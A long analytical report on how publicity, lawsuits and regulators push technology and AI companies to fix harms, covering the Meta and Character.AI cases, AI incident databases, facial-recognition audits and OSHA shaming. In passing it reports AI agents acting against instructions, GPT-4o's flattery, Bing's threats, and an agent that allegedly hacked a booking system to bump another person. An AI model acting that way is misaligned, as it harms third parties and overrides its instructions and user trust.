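In Los Angeles, a woman identified as KGM said that Instagram and YouTube had harmed her mental health as a child. Her lawyers showed the jury Meta documents about attracting teenagers while they were still "tweens". One memo showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, even though Instagram required users to be at least 13, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). This is the kind of information Shapira means, because nobody could learn it by using the app.

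The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million and assigned 70 percent of it to Meta. That is a tiny sum for either company, but the trial was a test case for about 2,000 other cases. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about safety. LAist reported that the New Mexico jurors had seen internal correspondence and heard from executives and former employees. Meta and Google said they would appeal the Los Angeles verdict.

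Two senators immediately used the Los Angeles verdict to press for a child safety bill they first introduced in 2022, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial*. Five months later, Meta settled with 48 states for $18 billion during a federal trial. ABC News' *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to a two-hour daily limit for minors, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and regular outside audits of its age checks. The audits are a structural change because someone outside Meta will measure whether a safeguard works.

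The verdicts support Shapira's claim that litigation reveals information that matters to people with power over a company. They are weaker evidence that ordinary customers act on it. The visible pressure on Meta came from jurors, senators and attorneys general, with no comparable sign of users or advertisers leaving.

Some of the information was also old. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research on Instagram and teenagers in 2021. Arturo Béjar, the first witness in the states' trial, had told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 about Meta's failure to protect young users. Meta introduced special accounts for teenagers in 2024, but it accepted the stricter limits only when it faced further trials. The threat of more verdicts may have mattered as much as anything the public learned.

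Béjar thinks the settlement still lets Meta define what counts as harm. Other critics wanted recommendation algorithms turned off by default for minors. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) raises another limitation, that teenagers restricted on one app move to another, and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules. Meta has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors, but the point is sound, and it also applies to a ban by a single chatbot company.

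The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* warns that using internal research as evidence may also make companies less willing to study harm to users. OpenAI has a similar reason to be careful about what it publishes. Bernard and Hendrix note that the October complaints cite the company's admissions about AI agents that acted against instructions, and that Iowa brought a separate claim over how OpenAI tests them. A developer that had chosen not to investigate its agents would have given the states less to quote, though a jury might punish it for that choice.

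### What the Character.AI settlement left unanswered

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle cases brought by Garcia and several other families. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability or details of the terms in the court filings.

A confidential settlement can stop the process Shapira describes before its most useful stage. Once the parties settle, discovery between them normally ends, and documents that a jury would have seen can remain private. In the Character.AI cases, those documents might have included evidence about Google. The families' lawyers claimed that the founders had developed the underlying technology at Google and left in 2021 after the company refused to release their chatbot. A trial could have shown whether Google held the chatbot back because of the dangers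 the families later alleged. If so, other developers would have learned something about the risk.

The settlement also left the main legal questions open. Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, lists whether a chatbot is a "product" under strict liability law, how to decide what caused a suicide, and whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. Calvert believes it does, and if courts agreed, most of these claims would fail. Judge Conway's ruling leaned the other way, but it was preliminary and other judges don't have to follow it. A developer deciding how much to spend on safeguards still can't tell whether it would be liable without them.

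The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented families in these cases, gives a more favorable account. In a joint statement with Character.AI that Calvert quotes, it praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety and said it would push for similar standards across the industry. Praise from a law firm during a settlement is weak evidence that the steps worked. But Character.AI had banned open-ended chats for minors before it settled, and the complaint had already made Setzer's story public. Families also have good reasons to settle, including privacy and avoiding years of arguments over their child's death.

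A confidential settlement hides less from the public when other plaintiffs continue their suits. The law center and Jain's group filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025. One family's settlement would not end discovery for the others in the San Francisco proceeding. OpenAI could still settle with all of them before trial, as TikTok and Snap did with KGM. Those settlements spared the two companies' executives the questioning that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, faced in front of the jury.

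## What do studies of many AI incidents show about who responds and how?

After a publicized AI failure, the company or person responsible makes a statement about half the time but changes the product much less often. Campaigns that attract wide attention get quicker responses than obscure ones, while courts and regulators have often taken years to force an organization to give up a system. These findings come from dozens or hundreds of cases, so a few famous scandals can't account for them. However, nearly all the cases come from news coverage, so they provide very little evidence about unreported failures.

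### How often companies do more than comment

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, made the broadest count of responses. They studied all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to AIAAIC, a volunteer-run incident database. They read 200 incidents closely to identify ten kinds of response, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo look for each kind in every entry and its linked news articles. One incident can appear in several rows of the table.

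| Response | Incidents | Share | Who was usually behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% | AI companies |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators and other public bodies |
| Lawsuit | 176 | 17% | Affected people |
| Content removal or product recall | 121 | 11% | AI companies |
| Penalty, such as a fine or ban | 114 | 11% | Regulators and other public bodies |
| Design change | 112 | 11% | AI companies |
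| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | General public |
| New law or policy | 79 | 7% | Regulators and other public bodies |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies |
| End of a product or feature | 47 | 4% | AI companies |

Xiao and colleagues sort these responses into four groups. Acknowledgment, meaning statements and public outcry, followed 54 percent of incidents. Investigations and lawsuits, which assign responsibility, followed 47 percent. Only 15 percent led to a remedy such as compensation or a fine, and 28 percent led to reform.

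The 28 percent overstates how often developers changed the way they work. Design changes, discontinued products and new laws or policies add up to only 238 incidents, or 22 percent, even if none of them overlap. The 28 percent must therefore also include content removals and product recalls, which are mostly patches and which Xiao and colleagues elsewhere describe as remedies. Governments, rather than companies, made most of the new laws and policies. Companies changed a design in 109 incidents, ended a product or feature in 39 and changed a policy in 29, so at most 17 percent of incidents led to a possible structural change by a company. Synthesia, which sells AI-generated video, probably made such a change. After someone used its product for a defamatory video, it limited content creation to verified business customers and banned topics such as politics.

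Xiao and colleagues checked the automated coding against human coding of 200 incidents. It was right about the response 87 percent of the time and about who had made it 79 percent of the time. Errors at that rate matter little for counts of the most common responses but could badly distort counts of rare ones. For example, the model found 47 incidents in which a product was discontinued. If it missed a discontinued product in only 5 percent of the other incidents, the true number would be about 98. The check covered just 20 incidents for each kind of response, too few to rule this out. But even 98 would be far below the 541 incidents in which those responsible made a statement.

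Richards and colleagues applied a stricter standard, looking for official responses to incidents. Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have used a tag for reports in which a developer, or an organization using its system, officially acknowledges an incident. By March 2025, only 48 of the 962 incidents had a tagged response. When the researchers read the reports on those 48, they found that about 97 percent of the tagged responses were not official. Some were reactions from victims, campaigners or lawmakers. In others, a company had only answered a journalist or regulator, often by blaming a supplier or the user.

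Official responses were very rare. The paper counts five, including Microsoft's apology for Tay and a report by the company behind a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy. It gives two totals for the tagged responses, 163 and 64. Only 163 fits the figure of 97 percent for responses that were not official, because five official responses out of 64 would make it 92 percent.

Xiao and colleagues found company statements in half of their incidents, while Richards and colleagues found almost no official responses. The results differ because a company's denial to a reporter counts as a statement but does not acknowledge the incident. Companies seem much more willing to answer criticism than to explain what went wrong. OpenAI's long account of its flattering GPT-4o update is an exception, but it appeared almost two months after Richards and colleagues downloaded their data.

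Developers sometimes make changes after first responding defensively. When Epic's algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than Epic had advertised, a company spokesperson replied that customers could tailor it themselves. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic later overhauled the algorithm completely and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data. Anyone who classified this incident from the first news reports would have missed these changes, which were the most important response.

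Richards and colleagues also found that knowing who was responsible did not make a tagged response more likely. The same organization had developed and deployed the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up about 9 percent of the database and 29 percent of those with a tagged response. Most of these involved deepfakes. A single incident, over fake nude images of students at a New Jersey high school, had 21 tagged responses, which covered the reactions of parents, the school, the police and legislators. Since the tags mostly record reactions from people other than developers, they are better evidence of what alarms the public than of how developers behave.

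### Why forced withdrawals took longer

Johnson and colleagues reconstructed 40 campaigns against algorithms, 16 of them outside the United States, to study how quickly organizations responded. They chose cases from many fields, but only ones with enough public records to establish a timeline. By the time of the study, organizations had abandoned 24 of the systems in at least one place, mostly by choice. Highly visible cases, judged by measures such as reposts, were more likely to get a timely reply. Every withdrawal that a court or regulator forced took much longer, often several years.

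The fastest cases resemble the viral incidents involving Bing and Grok. In May 2023 an activist posted screenshots of Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American nonprofit. They showed Tessa giving advice, such as counting calories, that could trigger an eating disorder. Two days later the association announced that it would shut Tessa down. An association executive had at first accused the activist of lying, then retracted the accusation when other users objected.

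A government agency in Oregon also responded quickly to publicity. The state's human services department had spent four years piloting an algorithm that helped staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. In 2022, two weeks after the Associated Press published an investigation of such tools, Oregon decided to drop its own. Senator Ron Wyden had contacted the department immediately after the story, so officials faced political pressure as well as bad press.

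The same process took three years in Arkansas. The state had adopted an algorithm called RUGS to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. RUGS severely cut many people's hours, and when one of them asked why, nobody in the state government could explain. Officials resisted calls to withdraw the algorithm until a state court invalidated it. Arkansas later paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs, while hundreds of others whose care had been cut received nothing. interRAI, the organization that developed the algorithm, did not have to contribute.

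Idaho used a formula to set individual care budgets for people with disabilities. Lawyers for these people spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice to win a settlement. The case forced the state to make the formula public, and the court found it arbitrary and unconstitutional. People whose budgets the state had cut kept their original amounts.

In the Netherlands, civil rights groups sued the government in 2018 over SyRI, a system that combined official records to flag possible welfare fraud. A court stopped SyRI's use in February 2020 because it violated the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights. Johnson and colleagues also mention payments of €30,000 to families whom an algorithm had falsely accused of fraud, but those payments relate to a separate scandal over childcare benefits.

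These delays don't prove that the legal route is inherently slow. Owners who give in early rarely end up in court, so the court cases are mostly ones in which persuasion and publicity had already failed. A state also depends on a system for allocating care far more than a nonprofit depends on a chatbot, and Arkansas officials had to rush to develop a replacement after the ruling. Also, 16 of the 40 systems were still in use, so looking only at successful campaigns makes publicity seem to work faster than it does.

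One of the forced withdrawals that Johnson and colleagues include is also doubtful, because Rite Aid had already given up facial recognition when the FTC banned it from using the technology. Regulators don't always need years to act. Italy quickly blocked ChatGPT with a provisional order, which their sample leaves out.

The slower cases sometimes achieved more for the people harmed. Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did not revisit the decisions they had made with it, such as job applications it had rejected. Idaho's settlement, by contrast, restored people's budgets. Publicity alone rarely achieved as much. One exception came in 2020, when British exam boards withdrew all their algorithm-assigned grades about a week after announcing them and used teachers' assessments instead. That failure was unusually easy to see because students all received their results at once and could compare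 them with what their teachers expected.

Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organizations used on people who might not know about them. Pittsburgh ran a predictive policing experiment for about 20 months before a research paper revealed it in October 2018. The city said the experiment had ended in June 2020, after students had organized against it, and banned the practice three months later. Publicity could have no effect until someone disclosed the system, so measuring from the first news report would leave out almost half the time between the start of the experiment and the ban.

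### Did companies fix only what auditors had publicized?

Public audits offer a cleaner test of publicity's effect, because researchers can measure the same fault before and after they name a company. In the best-known example, Gender Shades (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They ran products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on pictures of parliamentarians from six countries. All three products made the most errors on darker-skinned women. In May 2017, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates was 20.8 percentage points for Microsoft, 33.7 for Megvii's Face++ and 34.4 for IBM.

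Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results privately in December 2017, and The New York Times reported them the following February. IBM released a new version two weeks after the article, while Microsoft and Face++ took about four and a half months. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and found that the gap had fallen to 1.5 points for Microsoft, 3.6 for Face++ and 16.7 for IBM (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The three companies responded more slowly than most companies facing a viral incident, but they made their software more accurate, which is harder than adding a filter or a usage limit.

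It is less certain how much of the improvement the audit caused. Gender Shades had not named Amazon or Kairos, a smaller company. In August 2018, Amazon misclassified 31 percent of darker-skinned women and Kairos misclassified 22.5 percent. That makes naming companies look effective, but there were no 2017 results for these two, so they might have been improving as well. The named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted. This suggests they were responding to it, although that group also had the most room for improvement.

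*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the audited companies' products also performed well on tasks that auditors had not publicized. In October 2019 the researchers examined products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai. By then Raji and Buolamwini had publicly named Amazon too, but no earlier audit had covered Clarifai. The researchers used photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 each of darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. They counted an age guess as correct if it was within eight years. In the table, the gap is the difference in accuracy between a product's best and worst groups, in percentage points.

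| Company | Earlier public audit on gender | Gender accuracy | Gender gap | Age accuracy | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 99.9% | 0.25 | 74.1% | 29.5 |
| Amazon | Yes | 99.8% | 0.50 | 58.4% | 29.1 |
| Clarifai | No | 86.0% | 19.1 | 55.2% | 11.2 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost no gap on gender, where auditors had embarrassed them, but a very large one on age. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that auditors examine. Clarifai's results support the part of this argument that says audits lead to fixes, because Clarifai had not been audited earlier and still had a gender gap much like the one Microsoft and Amazon had largely removed.

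The age figures are weaker evidence. All three products were least accurate, or nearly so, at guessing age, so part of the gap may come from a harder task. A product that is right 99.9 percent of the time also cannot have a large gap. Clarifai, which no auditor had pushed to work on gender, had a smaller age gap than the two companies that had been pressured. Its low accuracy for everyone may have kept its gap small, but Amazon was only slightly more accurate overall and had a gap more than twice as large.

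The sample adds further uncertainty. If each celebrity contributed 20 photographs, as the researchers intended, one person who looks unusually young could change a group's accuracy by five points. The researchers also calculated ages from the dates attached to uploaded photographs, and those dates may be wrong. These errors could explain some of the 29-point gap, but probably not all of it. A better test would have measured age guessing in 2017 as well. Without those results, nobody can tell whether Microsoft had neglected the age gap or had already narrowed a larger one.

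Results on other tasks don't show a simple pattern of neglect either. Gender Shades had not tested celebrity recognition, yet Microsoft and Amazon had smaller gaps on it (3.9 and 6.7 points) than Clarifai (10.5). There is good evidence that naming a company can get it to fix the fault named, but only suggestive evidence that the company will ignore similar faults elsewhere.

Developers can also make narrow repairs without any publicity, because they tend to fix what they thought to test. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. After the launch, the team learned that the software was labeling mosques and synagogues as churches. Twitter had also tested its cropping algorithm for bias before users discovered that it favored some faces over others. Public attention may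 narrow a company's priorities, but it also brings in people who look for faults its own staff missed.

Gender Shades may have had larger effects later. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, IBM no longer makes facial recognition or analysis software. Microsoft decided to stop offering general-purpose tools that infer gender, age and several other traits from faces, which would end the age gap by removing the feature. Buolamwini founded the league, so it has an interest in crediting the audit. The league also mentions the murder of George Floyd in 2020 and growing opposition to surveillance, after which the audited companies limited sales to police to varying degrees. Johnson and colleagues found that many organizations cited the audit when they suspended sales or use of facial recognition, so it probably contributed to those decisions, though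 they came much more slowly than the first repairs.

An abandonment can also be limited to a single customer. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which predicted where crimes would happen, after about nine years. A month later, the company changed its name to Geolitica. Public records showed that it still had contracts with dozens of American cities, many previously undisclosed. Johnson and colleagues count PredPol among the 24 abandoned systems, so that total reflects the decisions of particular users more than whether developers withdrew their products.

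It is also hard to tell how long repairs last. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that most audits are still one-off evaluations, even though companies can change their systems often and without notice. Raji and Buolamwini took the unusual step of testing a second time, but only about two months after Microsoft and Megvii had released new versions. A developer could fix a fault in time for a follow-up test and reintroduce the fault in a later version without any of these studies recording it.

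### Why news reports can't measure quiet repairs

Suppose two developers each have 100 failures, of which 10 reach the news. Both fix three of those 10. The first developer also fixes the other 90 without telling anyone, while the second fixes none of them. An incident database would show 10 incidents and three repairs for each developer, so even researchers who coded every entry perfectly could not tell which developer was safer.

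The same problem affects comparisons between more and less visible cases. All 40 systems that Johnson and colleagues studied had faced public criticism, and the researchers needed enough documents to reconstruct what happened, so they could compare famous campaigns with less famous ones but not with failures that attracted no campaign. Developers will look less responsive in the databases than they are if they fix most failures quietly, and more responsive than they are if they mostly ignore failures until someone complains. News coverage alone can't show which is more common.

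Many repairs could go unrecorded. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that most AI audits are internal and that the public doesn't always learn about them. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that companies may make changes after a publicized incident without disclosing them, so their figure of 11 percent for design changes could be too low even for publicized incidents.

Who submits the reports also affects the data. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound. They suspect the number partly reflects the interests of a small team of editors, who had submitted many of those reports. They also learned from one frequent contributor that the number of articles attached to an incident can depend on when the contributor runs out of time. The article count is therefore an unreliable measure of how much publicity a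 failure received.

Larger collections don't solve this problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) combines 1,901 incidents from three databases, but compares them with companies' disclosures, not with later repairs. To learn how often unpublicized failures get fixed, researchers would need records kept regardless of publicity, such as a developer's own log of the faults it found and how it responded to each.

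## Why can publicity move a company when the threat of a lawsuit does not?

A company has more reason to fear publicity than a lawsuit when bad press is likely and expensive and a successful legal claim is unlikely. Slow courts also weaken the threat of a lawsuit, but often less than the plaintiff's poor odds of winning. If outsiders never learn of a failure, neither threat gives the company much reason to prevent it.

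### A simple model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a developer is considering a precaution, such as an extra month of testing, that would make a particular failure less likely. If the developer cares only about money, the precaution pays when:

cost < d × (v × R + s × D / (1 + r)^T)

Here, d is the reduction in the chance of failure, v is the chance that a failure becomes public, and R is the reputational cost. The chance that someone wins a legal claim over the failure is s, and D is the damages, which the company pays after T years. The discount rate, r, reflects the company's preference for paying later. At 10 percent a year, a $50 million bill due in four years is equivalent to about $34 million today.

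Suppose the precaution costs $5 million and lowers the chance of failure by 8 percentage points. A failure would have a 90 percent chance of becoming public, which would cost the company $100 million, and a 20 percent chance of leading to a successful claim for $50 million, payable after four years. The table shows the expected loss the precaution avoids with these numbers and with some of them changed.

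| Scenario | Publicity | Law | Total | Worth $5m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | $7.2m | $0.55m | $7.75m | Yes |
| Same, but damages due at once | $7.2m | $0.80m | $8.00m | Yes |
| Same, but the claim is certain to succeed after four years | $7.2m | $2.73m | $9.93m | Yes |
| Hidden failure: v = 2%, s = 1% | $0.16m | $0.03m | $0.19m | No |

With the starting numbers, the company would take the precaution even if nobody could sue, but fear of a lawsuit alone would not be enough to make it do so. Removing the four-year delay would add only $0.25 million to the legal threat, while making the claim certain to succeed would multiply the threat by five. At the original odds, damages would have to be about $460 million for the legal threat alone to justify the precaution.

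Delay matters more if managers are impatient. A manager who expects to leave before the company has to pay might apply a discount rate of 50 percent a year. The four-year delay would then reduce the legal threat by about four-fifths, as much as the poor odds do.

In the hidden case, the total falls to about $0.19 million, so the company saves money by skipping the precaution. The people harmed may suffer as much as in the first case.

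The model leaves out conscience and pressure from staff, which could lead a company to take a precaution even when it expects neither publicity nor a lawsuit. It also leaves out emergency orders such as Italy's block on ChatGPT, which cut OpenAI off from its Italian users within days.

Very large damages would also change the result. Anthropic theoretically faced $70 billion in damages. In the model, even a 1 percent chance of paying that much after two years would justify spending about $46 million on the precaution. This may help explain why Anthropic began buying books before anyone sued. But a company can't pay more than it has, as the people suing Clearview discovered, so damages above that amount add little to the threat.

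### Who has to be harmed for a company's reputation to suffer?

Some evidence suggests that reputational losses can be much larger than legal penalties. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2011) studied how share prices reacted when British financial regulators punished companies. According to the published version (2017), the regulators made only one public announcement in each case, and it gave the size of the penalty. This made it possible to separate the fine from the rest of the fall in the company's value. The rest, the reputational loss, was on average almost nine times the fine.

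But companies suffered this loss only when they had wronged their own customers or investors. When the victims were third parties, the share price rose slightly, if it moved at all. In the model, R would then be close to zero, so even if publicity were certain, it would not justify a precaution. Armour and colleagues conclude in a column for VoxEU that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties.

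The nine-to-one ratio may not apply to large penalties, since British fines in the period studied were tiny compared with later ones for rigging interest rates and currency markets. Share prices are also an incomplete measure of pressure. The women in Grok's sexualized images were mostly third parties, yet X changed the product after governments intervened.

### What happened when a regulator publicized safety violations?

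Some of the best evidence on publicity comes from American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects less than 1 percent of the workplaces it regulates each year, and the law limits its fines. In May 2009 it adopted a national rule that regional offices were to send a press release to local newspapers and the trade press when an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA did not announce the cutoff publicly.

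*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this rule as a natural experiment. A company with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA was more likely to publicize the larger penalty. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at other nearby workplaces in the same industry.

In a 2017 draft, Johnson estimated that a press release led to about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 5 kilometers, a fall of 73 percent. Those workplaces had about 0.45 fewer violations per inspection if the original penalty was above the cutoff. But crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, because offices did not follow the rule strictly. Johnson divided 0.45 by 0.26 to estimate the effect of a press release itself. The improvement lasted for all three years studied. Serious accidents also became less common,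 but they were so rare that the size of that effect is uncertain.

Johnson concluded that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The draft estimated 40 or more, counting only workplaces within 5 kilometers. The published figure is apparently higher because it includes workplaces farther away. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, reports that the effect weakened with distance but extended to 50 kilometers. For inspections, the draft counted only the effect on the workplace inspected. If ordinary inspections also make neighboring companies more careful, a press release is worth fewer inspections than these figures suggest.

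Companies might have improved because they feared either OSHA or how people would react to bad publicity. Johnson favors the second explanation. If managers had been learning what OSHA was likely to punish, they should have concentrated on the violations described in the press release, but they reduced other violations at least as much.

Companies probably feared how their workers would react. Press releases led to large improvements in counties where unions were relatively strong and none where they were weak. They also had almost no effect in states that let workers covered by a union contract decline to pay dues, which weakens unions. A worker who learns of a danger can demand a safer workplace or higher pay, or leave, and a strong union makes those demands harder to refuse. Areas with strong unions may differ in other ways, so the evidence is not conclusive.

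Customers sometimes reacted too. According to the Sanford School, Starbucks dropped a flavoring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicized its violations. A former head of OSHA told Johnson that company lawyers had said their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine.

Publicity also encourages workers to contact the regulator. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that after a press release, OSHA received about 15 percent more tips about workplaces in the same industry and county. The increase occurred mainly in states with strong unions and after releases that news outlets covered. The tips led to more inspections, so some companies may have improved because they feared OSHA. But the extra tips stopped after about six months, while Johnson found improvements lasting three years, so tips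 are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

OSHA's press releases differ from viral incidents because a regulator produced them. Inspectors can enter a factory and record a missing guardrail before anyone falls. OSHA could therefore publicize dangers that people outside the company might never have seen. None of the AI cases described so far began with a routine inspection. The workplace studies show that publicity can be very effective once an official has found the problem, but they provide much less evidence about problems that nobody is looking for.

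This kind of publicity also depends on officials choosing to continue it. Johnson told Corporate Crime Reporter in 2023 that OSHA's press releases had fallen from a few dozen to four or five a month after the study period ended in 2014. The agency still names some employers, such as a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer that in August 2026 faced $496,000 in proposed fines for exposing workers to silica (OSHA, *News Releases*, 2026).

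### Do lawsuits add anything to publicity and regulation?

If publicity is this powerful, lawsuits might be an expensive way to achieve very little. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) makes this argument about many products. The paper argues that product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay customers injured by their products, deserves credit only for safety improvements that companies would not have made anyway to protect their sales or obey regulations.

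Customers can punish a company without going to court. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35 to 5 percent after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Audi's American sales fell by 69 percent after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, although a government study later attributed the acceleration to driver error. Polinsky and Shavell expect this pressure to be strongest for widely sold products, because the press and regulators watch them closely and their makers have more sales to lose.

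Studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine found no measurable safety benefit from product liability. Aircraft manufacturers' liability and legal costs rose about ninefold from the 1970s to the 1980s, but researchers could not link any fall in fatal accidents to the increase. In product liability cases, plaintiffs and defendants together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim.

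The model above gives the same result when publicity is very likely. With the starting numbers, the threat of a lawsuit changes the company's decision only if the precaution costs between $7.2 million and $7.75 million. The company would take a cheaper precaution without the threat and reject a more expensive one despite it.

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, the law professors Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that the studies measured the effect of moving from ordinary negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, to a stricter rule based on defects. None compared a world with product lawsuits to one without them. Goldberg and Zipursky also cite a 1983 study based on interviews with executives, which found that product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave designers no clear direction.

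Another objection is that customers can take years to learn of a danger. Defective Firestone tires probably caused several hundred deaths before the company recalled them. A further objection is that neither a fine nor a fall in sales makes a company answer to the person it injured. This argument would justify product liability even if liability prevented no accidents.

Goldberg and Zipursky's most damaging objection to the claim that lawsuits are redundant is that publicity, regulation and lawsuits depend on one another. A lawsuit can uncover a danger that reporters and regulators then pursue. Suppose that, in the model, the public would learn of only 50 percent of failures without lawsuits, instead of 90 percent. Publicity would then contribute $4 million instead of $7.2 million, and the company would skip the $5 million precaution. Lawsuits would therefore be necessary for the company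 to take the precaution, although their direct contribution is only $0.55 million.

In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) accept that lawsuits can reveal dangers but doubt that this matters much for widely sold products, whose problems are likely to come out anyway. They also point out that they never proposed abolishing liability for all such products, and that their critics cite no study showing that liability has reduced accidents. The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI are evidence against their view that such problems are likely to come out without lawsuits, since most people first learned of the teenagers' deaths from those suits, even though ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

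The two sides disagree less about hidden risks. Polinsky and Shavell accept that customers may not react when losses are small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to a product. They also see a stronger case for liability when a company harms strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers aren't customers and can't respond by no longer buying from the company. This distinction between customers and strangers fits what Armour and colleagues found about share prices.

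But liability is not a dependable substitute when customers and regulators lack information. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a lawnmower shield that would stop flying stones but whose value customers and regulators don't understand. A court might order damages for leaving it out, or it might miss the shield's value for the same reason they did. In the model, v and s are both low in the hidden case because people can't report on or sue over a failure they don't know about.

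### Which of these conditions hold for AI chatbots?

Chatbots meet the first of Polinsky and Shavell's conditions because they are widely used and reporters watch them closely. A lawsuit would probably have added little for failures that users could post online immediately, such as Bing's threats and GPT-4o's flattery.

The second condition, strong regulation, is much weaker for chatbots. Polinsky and Shavell's examples include medicines that must pass clinical trials and cars that must meet crash standards. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that federal AI legislation in the United States is progressing slowly and that EU rules for high-risk systems are still to come. Lawsuits therefore have more room to improve chatbots than cars or medicines.

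Customers also can't be relied on to abandon a dangerous chatbot, because some like the behavior that worries experts, as the protests over GPT-4o's replacement showed. A developer in that position has to weigh the customers it would lose by taking a precaution.

Other failures harm people who are not customers. Axios reports that an Australian asked an AI agent, a system that can act on websites for its user, to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The user got the place he wanted, so he had little reason to complain, and the person who lost it may not have known that an AI was responsible.

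Employees might pressure AI developers as unionized workers pressured factories, especially if rival companies are eager to hire them. But AI staff might be less willing to risk their jobs, because they would mostly be protecting other people, while the factory workers were protecting themselves.

The odds of winning a lawsuit against an AI developer are uncertain. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks American courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to hold developers liable without proof of carelessness. Plaintiffs would have to show that testing or safeguards fell below a reasonable standard, which is hard while the industry is still working out that standard. Another law professor, Anat Lior, argues that a court can sometimes infer fault from the event itself, without examining the software, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

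A European product liability directive due to take effect in December 2026 will make it easier to seek compensation for harm caused by defective commercial AI software. This should make developers more cautious about failures when the victims know that software harmed them.

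## Which harms reach neither the news nor a court?

Harms tend to cause neither a scandal nor a lawsuit when they build up slowly, affect many people slightly, and are hard to trace to a product. A company may then have no financial reason to prevent them, even when prevention is cheap. Unreported AI harms leave no cases to study, so some of the best evidence comes from older industries whose secrets eventually became public.

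### What spreads and what a court can hear

A failure spreads easily if people can share it as a picture or short quotation, it happens at a single moment, and it has an identifiable victim and a named product. Grok's bikini pictures met all these conditions. A court needs a concrete injury, a person who will sue over it, proof of what caused it, and a defendant who can pay. A screenshot can embarrass a company without proving any injury, while a letter cutting someone's benefits proves a loss but seldom interests people who don't know the recipient.

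| | Easier to take to court | Harder to take to court |
|---|---|---|
| Easier to publicize | Adam Raine's suicide: a named victim, a named chatbot and saved conversations | Google's Gemini telling a student to die: a shocking quotation, but apparently no lasting injury |
| Harder to publicize | Idaho's cuts to disabled people's care budgets: a dull formula, but each person could show what they had lost | Turkish news sites losing 60 to 80 percent of their Google traffic: a decline that readers couldn't see, and no obvious legal right to a search ranking |

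Both Google examples date from November 2024 and come from *Whose Risks Count?*. The Turkish sites lost their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms.

The bottom-right cell matters most for hidden risks, but it is the hardest to fill accurately because nobody can list a harm that is completely hidden. Someone recorded the Turkish case, so it did reach the public in some form, and the news sites at least knew they were losing readers.

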